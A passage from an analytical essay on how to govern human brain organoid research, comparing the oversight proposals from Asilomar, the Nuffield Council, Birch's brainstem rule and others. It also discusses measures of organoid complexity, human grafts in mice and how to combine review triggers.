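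It is sensible to proceed with everything else before philosophers and neuroscientists agree about consciousness, but the risk is that no one ever sets the thresholds. The report recommends a two- to three-year process to draft guidelines on animal welfare, donor consent, misuse of research, communication and clinical use. That list omits sentience in an organoid in a dish, even though it was one of the main reasons for holding the meeting. Under the report's plan, the guideline work should stay connected to the academic discussion and might occasionally need to wait for it, but there is no deadline for proposing a threshold.

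The meeting produced no decisions, but Kreitmair told The Transmitter that researchers agreed organoids and assembloids were still too simple to need immediate action, which partly explains the lack of urgency. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who attended, similarly says in WBHM's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* that we probably haven't reached the point of worry, though it seems closer now that scientists are linking organoids together.

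These are informed judgements and may well be correct, but the experts have replaced "significantly more complex" with "complex enough to worry about" without saying so. Today's assembloids are arguably already much more complex than most organoids of 2021. If so, researchers have met the committee's condition as written, and the experts are really saying that it doesn't matter yet.

### Seven principles and a preference for guidance

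Seven working groups at Asilomar each designed an oversight system, and Linkenhoker found seven principles that they broadly shared:

- International scope, with authority spread between regions
- A wide range of members, including patients and ethicists as well as scientists
- Transparent decisions that the public can understand
- Little paperwork for researchers
- Quick responses to new science
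- Tolerance of ambiguity
- Stable funding from several sources

All of these are hard to object to, but some of them conflict. The people monitoring organoid research need information, and somebody has to provide it. They could keep that burden low by relying on published papers, conferences and contact with laboratories. But they would then learn about many organoids long after researchers had grown them, and might never learn about those in companies that don't publish.

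Funding is a practical problem too. The Dana Foundation helped pay for both the 2021 study and the Asilomar meeting, so the search for someone to oversee organoid research has depended quite heavily on one foundation's interest.

The working groups generally wanted "light touch" guidance rather than binding rules. As with the ISSCR guidelines, the pressure to comply would come mainly from journals, funders and the profession. Some participants thought the new body should be ready to recommend regulation if guidance failed, but not become a regulator itself. Collins reports a broad feeling that specific "bright lines" could endanger treatments while the science is changing quickly.

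Not everyone agreed. Guo-li Ming, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania who took part in the meeting, told The Transmitter that the system should be flexible, but that it was "equally important" to limit research aiming to create organoids that might approach consciousness-like states or experience pain. She wants national regulations with clearly defined risk levels.

Linkenhoker argues that monitoring should come with a "willingness to impose restrictions if needed". A purely advisory body couldn't impose restrictions itself, so if it noticed something alarming, it would have to persuade a funder, journal or government to act.

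### The Nuffield Council's proposals

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has taken the search furthest in a single country. In a 2024 briefing, it asked what proportionate regulation might look like and which features might indicate consciousness. It set up a working group in May 2025 to answer these questions for Britain, and published the group's report a year later.

The group also favoured deferral. It concluded that new legislation would be premature and disproportionate, because organoids are models of the brain and are not similar enough to real brains to need immediate legal protection. But the Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants the question kept under review, and wants the government to start working out how it could regulate such technologies later, so that ministers would have some options to start from if the need arose.

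For now the group prefers "soft" regulation, mainly best-practice guidance from an alliance of regulators, funders, tissue banks, journal editors and neuroscientists. The guidance would include the shared definition and signs of sentience that Jackson called for. These could support the proposed framework for extra, mandatory review.

The group suggests three kinds of evidence for such a framework. The most obvious comes from the model itself, such as biological complexity comparable to that of a human or a protected animal. The researchers' methods may also matter, such as connecting an organoid to a computer so it can interact with its surroundings. Their aims may matter too, such as reproducing a pain response.

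A committee would struggle to assess how complex the tissue is, but it can read about the methods and aims in the research proposal before anyone grows anything. It could look more closely at a project that aimed to reproduce a pain response, whether or not the result was likely to feel pain. Methods and aims are probably the most usable trigger for closer review in any of these oversight proposals, though they would miss an organoid that became sentient by accident.

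It is less clear who would make the extra review mandatory. Best practice guidance can't compel anyone, so funders would presumably have to require the review as a condition of their grants. The guidance is also meant for private companies, but it would have as little power over them as the ISSCR guidelines do.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also went further than the Asilomar participants towards making monitoring possible. It recommends that every British institution, including commercial ones, require researchers to log all neural organoid projects with the institution's research governance team and update the entry if their plans change. Biobanks, funders, regulators and institutions would then meet to discuss collecting the data centrally. The government could use this record to judge whether it was time to end the deferral and legislate.

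Logging a project doesn't require approval, and a researcher could probably do it in a few minutes. It would also be the easiest part of the British plan to copy for brain emulation. A laboratory could log the species, the brain region and the planned tests before running a model.

### The UK alliance

On 29 October 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced the alliance's formation in *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*. The council will convene and lead the alliance. Members include the Health Research Authority, the Human Tissue Authority, the British Neuroscience Association and two bodies concerned with animal research.

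None of these regulators covers organoids in a dish, and joining the alliance doesn't change that. The council describes the alliance as a forum in which members contribute "within their respective remits". The alliance will consider anticipated developments as well as current research, including organoids combined with animals or computers. Its guidance will probably cover consent, animal welfare and a shared understanding of sentience.

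In July, the BNA expected the guidance to also cover research monitoring. The October announcement doesn't mention monitoring or the central record, although its list of topics may be incomplete. If the alliance leaves both out, it could agree on a good definition of sentience and still not learn when an organoid first meets it.

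## Bioethicists' proposals for graded limits

The Asilomar participants and the Nuffield group both wanted triggers for extra review but deferred setting the thresholds. Bioethicists had already been debating the subject for years. De Jongh, Massey and colleagues (2022), in *Organoids*, reviewed 62 publications on the ethics of all kinds of organoid and found that 49 raised brain organoids as an issue. Informed consent, the next most common theme, came up in 31.

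Many writers say only that research on conscious organoids would need some restrictions. A few propose a trigger, a duty that follows from it and sometimes a ceiling. They mostly agree that today's organoids are very unlikely to be sentient, but they disagree about what should count as a warning sign.

### Tiers based on fetal development

Koplin and Savulescu (2020) object in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* that the rules protect the wrong things. The ISSCR's 2016 guidelines recommended specialised review for some embryo models but not for brain organoids, even if they could have experiences, because brain organoids can't become human organisms. The objection still applies because neural organoids remain exempt.

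Koplin and Savulescu propose three tiers. Organoids that could not plausibly be conscious would stay under the existing rules for stem cells and human tissue. Once an organoid could plausibly be conscious, researchers would owe it some protection against suffering. If it might also develop advanced abilities such as self-awareness, they would have to look after its wider welfare too.

Under Koplin and Savulescu's proposal, protection against suffering would start when an organoid resembles the brain of a fetus at 20 weeks. Some estimates put the beginning of consciousness at about 25 weeks and of pain at about 30, but Koplin and Savulescu use 20 because they don't think the evidence can rule it out. They regard the fetal comparison as a coarse substitute for finer measures based on brain activity, which they would like researchers to develop.

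Under Koplin and Savulescu's proposal, a laboratory that wants to study dementia in a mature organoid past this point would have to show that the expected benefits outweigh the possible harm to the organoid, and that tissue with no chance of consciousness couldn't answer the question. It should use as few organoids as possible, choose ones with no more capacity for suffering than the study needs, and reduce any harm, for instance by giving an anaesthetic first. Koplin and Savulescu adapted most of these conditions from the ethics of animal research. They also suggest that researchers might edit an organoid's genes to make it less conscious or unable to feel pain.

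The top tier covers mature organoids that can interact with their surroundings, perhaps through muscle tissue or a robotic body. Researchers would screen them for any abilities they could plausibly develop, and might have to provide them with company. A committee could usually tell from the research plan whether an organoid will have a robotic body, so this trigger is easier to apply than the fetal comparison.

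None of the tiers sets an absolute limit on harm, so even severe, long-term suffering would be allowed if the research were critically important. Koplin and Savulescu argue that absolute bans on harming others apply only to persons, who have complex abilities such as rationality and moral agency, and that a conscious organoid is unlikely to be a person. Researchers already harm mice, which are conscious, when the benefits seem large enough.

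The fetal comparison is hard to apply to real organoids. A cortical organoid might closely match the cortex of a 20-week fetus but have none of the other regions that cortex connects to, and it isn't clear whether such an organoid would count. The comparison would also be useless for an emulation of a fly. The duties would transfer to emulations much more easily, because a laboratory could run as few copies as possible, or use a simpler model, whatever triggered the duties.

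### The brainstem rule

In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (2024), Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, looks for a line that people with rival theories of consciousness could all accept. He asks which theories have enough evidence that ignoring them would be irresponsible, rather than which theory is right. His book on borderline cases, *The Edge of Sentience*, came out the same year.

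Birch describes a range of views on which brain mechanisms sentience requires. At one end, it requires mechanisms that only primates have. At the other, it requires only the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, or something that does a similar job in an insect. On the views in between, it requires the neocortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain, or perhaps the equivalent in a bird. Birch calls a system a "sentience candidate" if at least one credible view implies that it is sentient and there is enough evidence to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions.

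Under his brainstem rule, a neural organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it develops or connects to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. An artificial substitute would also count. The organoid's size makes no difference. Bees are sentience candidates with about a million neurons, and some organoids already have about as many but lack anything like a brainstem.

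Birch chose the brainstem because theorists who disagree about what produces sentience agree that humans can't be sentient without one. Some think the midbrain itself produces sentience. Others think the cortex does, and that the brainstem only keeps the cortex active. Both groups accept that someone whose brainstem has irreversibly stopped working feels nothing, which is part of why doctors can take organs from brain-dead donors. If an organoid had a working brainstem, the midbrain theories would imply that it was probably sentient, and Birch thinks this is enough to start considering precautions.

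Researchers could cross this line fairly soon. In a 2019 experiment, human organoids grew connections into a piece of mouse spinal cord and made the attached muscle contract. Birch imagines a version that uses a mouse's whole living brainstem, which would make the organoid a sentience candidate.

Birch suggests that a government could ban that type of organoid, either for a fixed period or indefinitely, or license the research much as Britain licenses animal experiments. Under licensing, a review board would weigh harms against benefits, and researchers would explain why an organoid without brainstem structures wouldn't do. He thinks a government might reasonably use both approaches, for different organoids. Birch and Browning (2020), in *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, had already suggested bringing potentially sentient organoids under animal research law. Their proposal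 was broader, since regulation would also be triggered by a discernible thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, or cortical subplate, a layer beneath the developing cortex.

A very large assembloid made only of cortical tissue would never trigger the brainstem rule, although some theories locate sentience in the cortex. Birch accepts that there may be other routes to becoming a sentience candidate, but the rule doesn't identify them. A laboratory could also avoid the rule by leaving out the brainstem, much as embryo researchers could avoid the ISSCR's old rule by leaving out the placenta-forming cells. Birch's rule should last longer than the ISSCR's did, because it depends partly on what the tissue does and also covers substitutes for a brainstem.

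For brain emulation, the rule would take effect early and then provide no further guidance. Any complete emulation of a vertebrate's brain would include a model of its brainstem, so the rule would treat a zebrafish emulation the same as a human one.

Other philosophers would set a lower threshold for protection. Niikawa and colleagues (2022) favour giving human brain organoids animal welfare protections by default while their consciousness remains uncertain. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, a paper on the legal questions, cites them for the claim that several theories suggest even existing organoids could be conscious. If uncertainty is enough to require protection, much current research would have to provide it, whereas almost none would under Birch's rule.

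### Categories and sliding scales

The EU-funded HYBRIDA project drew up guidelines for all kinds of organoid research. Andreescu, Baertschi and colleagues, in *Executive summary of HYBRIDA's operational guidelines*, describe four categories much like the ISSCR's, except that neural organoids are higher up. A kidney or liver organoid is in category 1a, with ordinary cell cultures. Neural organoids and simple neural assembloids are in 1b, where researchers should consider the ethics specifically and make certain declarations to the authorities. Complex neural assembloids are in category 2 and need approval from an ethics committee. The examples of prohibited research in category 3 all involve embryos or embryo models.

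HYBRIDA's example of a complex assembloid is a cortical organoid connected to sensory and possibly motor systems. Laboratories seem to have built these already, including the four-part model of the pathway that carries pain signals. HYBRIDA's guidelines would therefore require approval for some current research, even though they describe the chance of consciousness in current organoids as negligible. The added burden is fairly small, since a committee would only have to review the most elaborate projects. The main difficulty is that an assembloid counts as simple if it doesn't reach "high order brain functions", and a committee may not be able to tell whether it does.

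An Asia-Pacific working group that met in Singapore in November 2024 prefers a sliding scale. Its consensus, set out in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026), is that researchers should need a stronger justification the closer their work brings an organoid to sentience. They would have to show that their aims are important, that they need organoids to achieve them and that a less troubling method wouldn't work. The group doesn't think sentience alone would justify a complete ban, because society already allows research on sentient animals.

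A sliding scale avoids arguments about whether an organoid is at 19 weeks or 20, but it sets no point at which somebody has to check the organoid. A committee would also need to judge how close an organoid is to sentience, and Ishida and colleagues accept that there is no well-established way to detect sentience.

China may already have gone further than any of these proposals. According to Ishida and colleagues, its April 2025 national guidelines require real-time monitoring of electrical activity and cap the complexity of organoids to prevent consciousness from emerging. The guidelines also require ethics committees to include neurobiologists, which the ISSCR doesn't require of its review bodies. The cap on complexity is a firm limit, but its effectiveness depends on how well complexity is measured.

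In August 2026, Huang, Luo and colleagues also argued for graded regulation in *The precautionary principle and the ethical governance of human brain organoid research*. They proposed safeguards in proportion to the risk and rules that can change with the science. They called for stronger international coordination, partly because of "ethics dumping", in which researchers take work to countries with weaker rules. They also warned that similarity to brains is a limited basis for judging organoids, which is a problem for the 20-week line. Savulescu is an author of both papers.

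The agreement between these proposals carries less weight because some of the same people worked on several of them. Koplin was a joint first author of the Asia-Pacific paper, Savulescu helped organise the meeting that led to it, and Birch commented on a draft.

| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koplin and Savulescu | Resemblance to a 20-week fetal brain, then potential for advanced abilities | Justify and minimise harm, then screen for abilities and meet welfare needs | None |
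| Birch | A working brainstem, or a substitute, that produces sleep-wake cycles | Ethical review modelled on animal research, if the work is allowed | Possible ban on that type of organoid |
| Andreescu and colleagues | A complex neural assembloid | Approval by an ethics committee | None among the examples for neural organoids |
| Ishida and colleagues | Closeness to sentience, with no fixed steps | A stronger justification | None |

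### Calls for a halt

Some people have asked for a stricter response. In October 2019, the Guardian reported that Elan Ohayon, director of the Green Neuroscience Laboratory in San Diego, wanted funders to freeze research that puts human brain organoids into animals, along with other work with a reasonable chance of making organoids sentient. The freeze would not have covered the whole field, and its restriction on work that might make organoids sentient resembles the targeted ban that Birch later considered.

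Koplin and Savulescu argue that stopping organoid research altogether would be "no less alarming" than creating conscious organoids, given what the research could do for patients. Birch also rejects a general ban but doesn't consider a targeted one drastic. He compares it to the 14-day limit on embryo research, under which society gives up some knowledge and scientists work on other things.

A ban on human organoids could also just move the problem to other species. *‘Consciousnessoids’*, a paper on using organoids to study consciousness, suggests that it might be better to work on primate organoids than on human ones suspected of partial consciousness. But it acknowledges that primate organoids could also feel pain, so it is hard to see how the switch would address concerns about suffering.

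It isn't clear that the public wants a ceiling either. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) reports no shared understanding of where the red lines should be, and recommends asking people in Britain whether they think there should be any.

### The precautionary argument

Most of these proposals depend on some version of the same argument:

1. There is a credible chance that some organoids are sentient, or will be.
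2. If they are, research could seriously harm them.
3. Where there is a credible chance of serious harm, people should take precautions in proportion to the risk, without waiting for proof.

It follows that researchers and regulators should take proportionate precautions with those organoids.

Birch's own principle is slightly weaker. He says it is reckless or negligent to create a risk of suffering for a sentience candidate without considering which precautions would be proportionate. A government could satisfy this by discussing the question properly and then doing very little, as long as it reached a decision. The National Academies' choice to wait in 2021 doesn't violate the principle, because the principle applies only once an organoid is a sentience candidate.

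### Is there a credible chance of sentience?

The usual objection is that any tissue could qualify. Nobody can prove that a kidney organoid isn't conscious, and some theories imply that it is. Under the strongest form of integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how tightly a system's parts affect one another, kidney and heart organoids would have some experience. If this were enough to establish a credible chance of consciousness, the argument would cover nearly everything in a biology laboratory and give no specific guidance about brain tissue.

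Birch replies that a theory needs evidence before it can affect policy. For example, people born without a cerebellum, at the back of the brain, have problems with movement but can have otherwise normal cognitive development. This counts against judging consciousness by the number of neurons, because the cerebellum has about 69 billion and the cortex only 16 billion. Evidence like this lets us set some theories aside even though nobody knows which of the others is true. Organ donation already depends on this, because doctors who remove organs from brain-dead donors set aside the possibility that the spinal cord is sentient.

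This seems right, and it deals with the kidney organoid, but it shifts the disagreement to which theories to consider. Birch excludes the strong form of integrated information theory as too speculative, and admits that deciding what it would be irresponsible to ignore is partly a value judgement. Someone who considered more theories could conclude that existing organoids already qualify, while someone who refused to act on the midbrain theories would have little reason to accept the brainstem rule.

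Birch and Browning also deliberately set a low standard of evidence for triggering limits. They would act on the neuroscientist Björn Merker's midbrain theory, even though they accept that it has few supporters and fairly weak evidence. That is reasonable if reaching a limit leads to a review, but harder to accept if it leads to a ban, because a theory that is probably false could then stop a whole line of research.

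People often go from saying that organoid sentience is possible to treating it as fairly likely. Those who think present-day organoids are far too simple to feel anything can accept that sentience is possible and still deny that there is a credible chance of it. The precautionary argument is therefore much stronger for a future organoid with a brainstem than for today's organoids.

### Would the harm be serious?

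An organoid in a dish usually has no pain receptors, but Koplin and Savulescu argue that the membranes around the brain, which do have them, might develop too, and that an organoid could suffer in other ways, such as from sensory deprivation. Birch, like the National Academies, cites phantom pain, and adds that mechanisms for hunger, thirst or cold might also be active in an organoid without a body.

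These replies show that harm is possible but reveal little about how bad it would be. Koplin and Savulescu think it plausible that a being's capacity for suffering depends on the richness of its mental life. If so, a barely conscious organoid would probably suffer less than a mouse. They also suggest that painless killing most clearly harms a being that is self-aware and has desires about the future. Throwing away a merely conscious organoid would then be much less serious than keeping it in pain. But laboratories can grow organoids in large numbers, so a small harm to each could add up.

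The any-tissue objection is weaker here. Even if a kidney organoid had some faint experience, the experience might not be unpleasant. Integrated information theory doesn't yet explain what makes an experience feel good or bad, so it gives no reason to think ordinary tissue suffers.

Serious harm to an organoid also has to be compared with serious harm to patients. Someone with severe depression is certainly suffering, while the organoid might not be. Koplin and Savulescu allow for this: the more important the research, the greater the potential harm they require before it is blocked. They also say that it is worse to overlook a capacity an organoid has than to imagine one it lacks, but only if all else is equal, which it isn't when a delay would leave patients without treatment.

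### Are the measures proportionate?

Even a very small chance of sentience easily justifies a little paperwork, but a ten-year moratorium on the only good model of a disease would require a much higher chance or a much worse harm. This is another answer to the worry about kidney tissue, since the proportionate response to a negligible risk is to do nothing.

Birch argues that patients would lose little from a targeted ban, because researchers could do much valuable work on simpler neural organoids or on other organs. This is probably true of patients with kidney disease. The argument is less convincing for people with depression or autism, since the organoids most useful for studying these conditions may be the ones most like a working brain. These people would lose the most from a ban, and they have few good alternatives.

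Blocking research on organoids that might be sentient could also harm animals. Ishida and colleagues warn that researchers may instead use more mice, which are certainly sentient. Birch wants review boards to compare organoid research with the animal research it could replace, and thinks governments should consider banning some animal experiments if organoids could replace them. This is a strong argument for review over prohibition, but it assumes that current protections for animals are roughly adequate. People who think we already treat laboratory mice badly won't be reassured that a sentient organoid would get the same treatment.

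Finding out where to draw the line also poses a dilemma, according to McKeown (2023) in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*. To learn what separates conscious organoids from the rest, researchers might have to make a conscious one. If they avoid doing so, they may keep causing suffering without knowing it. An early and somewhat arbitrary line, such as 20 weeks, would reduce the need for that experiment but would restrict research on some organoids that feel nothing.

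## What complexity measures and what it misses

Most proposals for limiting organoid research would tighten review as organoids become more complex. But an organoid can be complex in at least five ways. It can have many neurons, many cell types, mature tissue, connections between brain regions, or a body or environment to interact with. It can have one of these and almost none of the others, so a rule based on complexity needs to specify which kind.

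### Five kinds of complexity

The number of neurons is the simplest measure. A researcher can estimate it by breaking up a few organoids from a batch and counting the cells, or more roughly by measuring the organoids' diameter. According to the 2025 Asilomar Conference report, today's organoids can contain one to two million neurons. They vary a lot in size. Undark describes month-old brainstem organoids about a millimetre wide, and a multi-region organoid from 2025 as big as a small blueberry. Laboratories are trying to grow organoids with blood vessels, which could take them past the usual limit of a few millimetres. Joining organoids also increases the number of neurons.

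Researchers measure the variety of cells by looking for proteins typical of each type or by checking which genes individual cells are using. The variety depends partly on what the tissue connects to. *Spatially defined axonal guidance in neural organoids with micropatterned microfluidic channels* cites an experiment in which nerve fibres from a thalamic organoid grew into a cortical one, and the cortical cells became more diverse.

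Maturity is how far the tissue has developed compared with a fetal or infant brain. Age is a rough substitute for it. Undark reports that organoids older than nine months have some features that brain cells usually acquire after birth, but a five-year-old organoid is nothing like the brain of a five-year-old child. *Beyond consciousness*, by Kataoka, Niikawa and colleagues, describes organoids as structurally immature and notes in particular that they lack blood vessels, sensory feedback and functional circuits.

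Connections are harder to measure. Researchers can look for synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. *Single rosette-based generation of uniform cortical assembloids* reports staining proteins from the sending and receiving sides of a synapse and finding them in the same spots. This shows that the junctions exist, but testing whether signals cross them requires stimulating one part of the tissue and measuring the response in another. *Decoding Pain* describes such a test on mouse sensory neurons growing next to mouse spinal cord neurons. Stimulating the sensory neurons made the spinal ones more active, and drugs that block the receptors for glutamate, a chemical messenger, stopped the response. That is good evidence that the connection works, but it doesn't show whether the cells feel anything.

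An organoid's exchange with a body or environment depends on its inputs and outputs. Ordinarily it has no senses, muscles, or body to keep warm and fed. Researchers can supply some of these without making the tissue more complex. Kataoka and colleagues describe DishBrain, a culture of human neurons that learned to play a simplified version of the computer game Pong through electrodes. The neurons had no tissue structure, so they didn't even form an organoid.

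### Why complexity might matter

The case for reviewing more complex systems more strictly is fairly intuitive. The animals that most people accept as sentient have many neurons of many types, with working connections and a body. A single neuron in a dish has almost none of this and presumably feels nothing. Nobody knows where sentience begins between the two, so each step towards the animal seems to make sentience a little more likely. If precautions should be proportional to the chance of sentience, review should get stricter with each step.

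Different kinds of complexity often increase together, so a researcher who measures one kind learns something about the others. For example, the Asilomar report suggests that connecting organoids might make each of them larger and more sophisticated.

It is reasonable, as a rough generalisation, to treat more complex organoids as more likely to be sentient, but only if the added complexity is of a kind that matters for sentience. Adding a million cortical neurons or a piece of muscle would make an organoid more complex, but it isn't obvious that either would bring it closer to feeling anything.

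### The bee and the cerebellum

Some organoids have more neurons than a honeybee's brain, which has about a million. The Asilomar report treats this as a reason to keep monitoring organoids, because scientists increasingly think bees may be sentient.

This is a good reason not to be reassured by small numbers of neurons. If bees can feel, a million neurons can be enough, but it doesn't follow that any million would be. Undark compares organoids to a broom closet or a stairwell, which nobody would call a skyscraper. A bee's brain is small but complete. It takes in smells and sights, controls flight and keeps a body alive, and people suspect that bees are sentient largely because of how they behave.

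The human cerebellum is an even harder case for relying on neuron counts. It normally holds roughly four-fifths of the brain's neurons, but as Birch points out, people can be conscious without one.

This evidence has limits. The brains of people born without a cerebellum may have reorganised to compensate. These cases also show only that humans can be conscious without a cerebellum, not that a cerebellum on its own would feel nothing. Still, if consciousness depended mainly on the number of neurons, lacking four-fifths of them ought to affect it greatly, and it doesn't seem to.

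A common explanation is that the cerebellum consists of many similar circuits that work in parallel and interact little, while regions of the cortex constantly send signals back and forth. If this is right, a very large cerebellar organoid would be less worrying than a much smaller assembloid with the right connections.

### The pain pathway

The four-part assembloid that carries pain signals has connections that a cerebellar organoid would lack. Its four organoids stand in for the stages of the body's pain pathway, which runs from sensory neurons through the spinal cord and thalamus to the cortex. A rule based on the number of connected regions would rank the assembloid near the top.

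But Alta Charo told NPR that the network lacks the circuitry to feel pain. She distinguishes the pathway that carries the signal from whatever makes the signal unpleasant, and argues that suffering requires the latter. The sensory and spinal organoids bring a signal to the cortical tissue, but they don't give that tissue any new capacity to find it unpleasant.

Charo assumes that an assembloid would need something like the circuitry that makes pain unpleasant for people. Kataoka and colleagues are less sure that human brains are a good guide, because researchers choose which regions to fuse and the result doesn't follow normal development. They acknowledge that an assembloid could have a form of consciousness alien to our current understanding. This is hard to rule out, but it applies equally to an assembloid that models movement, so it gives no special reason to worry about the one that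 models pain.

So Charo is probably right. A rule that counted regions would raise a false alarm, but a committee could read the plan, see which regions were missing and approve the project.

### Do organoids lack links between the thalamus and cortex?

The thalamus passes sensory signals to the cortex and receives signals back. According to the Asilomar report, current organoids are unlikely to be conscious partly because they "lack the thalamocortical connectivity thought to be essential for consciousness in mammals".

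This is true of a single cortical organoid, but laboratories had already made assembloids with these connections. *Protocol for generating human assembloids to investigate thalamocortical and corticothalamic synaptic transmission* (Nityanandam, Patton and colleagues, 2025), published nine months before the Asilomar meeting, explains how to make them and how to record from individual cells with a fine glass pipette. Activity changes the strength of the connections, either briefly (short-term plasticity) or lastingly (long-term plasticity).

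*Novel advanced patient-derived in vitro models of pediatric movement disorders* also reports that thalamocortical assembloids reproduce the projections between thalamus and cortex in both directions. *Recreating the human brain* describes assembloids in which researchers used a variant of the gene CACNA1G to change activity in the thalamic part and check that the pathway worked.

These assembloids still don't have everything that links the thalamus and cortex in a person. A 2023 review, *Diencephalic organoids*, listed several missing parts:

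- Inhibitory neurons from the thalamic reticular nucleus, which help regulate traffic between the thalamus and the cortex
- Input from sensory cells
- Separate thalamic nuclei, which connect to different areas of the cortex
- Separate areas within the cortical tissue

Some of these gaps may have closed since. The reviewers had already grown organoids resembling the reticular nucleus, so at least one of the missing parts existed and only had to be added.

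More accurately, organoids lack a complete thalamocortical system. That is less reassuring than having no connections at all, because laboratories could add the missing parts one at a time, and each addition might look minor to the committee reviewing it. Birch and Browning's proposal to regulate organoids with a discernible thalamus would arguably cover some of these assembloids already.

The Asilomar report's broader conclusion probably still holds, since it also relies on organoids having no senses, muscles or body to regulate. But if the absence of a particular connection is a reason not to regulate organoids, somebody needs to check regularly that it is still absent.

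### Human tissue in a mouse's brain

Transplanted organoids do get a body. In September 2026, Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford reported in *Nature* that it had transplanted human organoids into mice engineered to lack most of their cortex. Human neurons develop about 20 times more slowly than mouse neurons, so the mouse neurons normally take up the available space and connections first. The researchers prevented this by deleting a gene, so that the mice developed only 2% of their cortex, according to Live Science's *Scientists shrank mice's brains and replaced the missing tissue with human 'organoids'*. A few days after birth, each mouse received about four organoids through a syringe.

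Cottier's *Transplanted human 'mini brains' mesh with mouse minds* reports that the organoids began with about 100,000 neurons each and grew to a total of roughly four million within a few months. The mice had lost about 14 million neurons, according to KMUW's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026), so the human tissue replaced less than a third of them. Yet IBTimes Australia's *Stanford Scientists Create 'Xenocortical' Mice With Human Brain Tissue*, citing Stanford's own account, reports that the graft made up more than 90% of the cortical tissue by volume after about three months. Both figures could be right, but a limit based on volume would treat this mouse very differently from a limit based on neuron count.

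The graft is complex in other ways. It has a blood supply, and its nerve fibres reach the spinal cord. It contains many types of cortical cell, including von Economo neurons, which seem important for social behaviour in primates, elephants and dolphins. Cottier reports that nobody has documented these neurons in an organoid grown in a dish. But the tissue doesn't form the normal layers of a human cortex, and after six months it was only about as developed as the brain tissue of a six-month-old fetus.

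It is hard to say what the human tissue does for the mouse. Mice without it moved so normally that Pașca says you couldn't tell by looking at them, but they did worse on tests of memory and social behaviour. The mice with grafts did better on both, which suggests that the human neurons helped.

Outside scientists were more cautious. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich says the study documents the integration well at the level of cells and anatomy, "but not functionally". The tissue needs connections to work as part of the brain, but their presence doesn't prove that it does. Moritz Helmstaedter, who studies brain wiring at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, doubts that anyone can yet assess whether the hybrid reproduces properties of a human brain or only resembles one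 superficially.

The experiment is another reason not to rely on neuron counts, because neither the number of neurons the mice lost nor the number they gained is enough to tell whether they could suffer. They lost 14 million neurons with little visible effect on how they moved. If the midbrain produces sentience, they could probably still suffer without a cortex, but if the cortex produces it, their capacity to suffer may have depended on whether the graft worked as a cortex.

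The researchers set a limit based on architecture and used age to enforce it. According to KMUW, they stopped when the human cells were about six months old, before the cells could form a connection in the mouse's brain that experts on human development consider a hallmark of consciousness. Human neurons mature largely at their own pace inside a mouse, so age was a sensible guide to when the connection might form. Tracking age is also much easier than inspecting the wiring of every animal's brain.

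Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University who served on the study's external ethics board, agreed with stopping there, but asked whether an animal on its way to developing consciousness might already have different interests.

The same graft could be more worrying in another species. Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute, who wasn't involved in the study, points out that human neurons would survive longer in a larger, longer-lived animal and could form more meaningful circuits. Pașca told Live Science that he doesn't think transplanting human organoids into monkeys is justified at this point. Kataoka and colleagues report that other researchers had done this by 2020, though without replacing a monkey's cortex.

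### Counting neurons and checking architecture

A neuron count is still useful for quick screening. A laboratory can estimate in advance how many neurons its organoids will have, and two people who check the estimate should get roughly the same answer. For example, a regulator could ask laboratories only to log a single cortical organoid with fewer than 100,000 neurons, and to give more detail about larger ones.

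Reviewers must examine an organoid's architecture to learn whether it has the structures that a theory of consciousness requires, such as a working brainstem or loops between the thalamus and cortex. This takes expertise, and the reviewers also have to decide which theories to consider. Kataoka and colleagues note that different theories emphasise the upper brainstem, the back of the parietal cortex or the prefrontal cortex. An architectural check can therefore identify organoids that deserve precautions, but it can't prove that they feel anything. Recordings of their activity might add some evidence.

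Examining the architecture of every organoid in hundreds of laboratories would take too long. A regulator could use easily checked triggers to choose which projects to examine this closely.

### Combining weak triggers

Any single, easily measured trigger would miss something important. A limit on the number of neurons would miss a small thalamocortical assembloid. A rule about joining different brain regions would miss the mouse grafts, which used only cortical organoids. A rule about bodies would miss everything in an ordinary dish. A single trigger is also easier to avoid, since a laboratory only has to stay below one threshold.

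Suppose a regulator uses three triggers, based on neuron count, age and connected regions. In this invented example, each trigger flags 60% of the organoids that deserve a closer look and 10% of those that don't, and the triggers' errors are independent.

| Rule | Worrying organoids caught | Harmless organoids flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of the three | 94% | 27% |
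| At least two of the three | 65% | 3% |

Reviewing a project when any of the three triggers applies misses only the worrying organoids that all three miss, about 6% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). It also produces nearly three times as many false alarms as relying on a single trigger. Requiring two of the three triggers catches slightly more worrying organoids than a single trigger does, with far fewer false alarms.

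Real triggers would do less well than this because their mistakes overlap. For example, a regulator who knows an organoid's neuron count learns little from its diameter, since both measure size. The regulator would learn more by also checking whether the organoid has a body or which brain regions it contains.

The best rule also depends on what a trigger leads to. If a specialist only spends an hour reading the research plan, one trigger should be enough. If the experiment has to pause, the regulator should probably wait for at least two triggers and check the architecture first.

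## Testing for consciousness in tissue that cannot behave

A regulator who has flagged an organoid because of its size or architecture will probably want to test it for consciousness. But the National Academies committee found that most methods of assessing consciousness and pain depend on observing the behaviour of whole animals (finding IV.2), so they don't work on organoids. Recordings from an organoid's neurons don't settle whether it is conscious either (finding IV.1).

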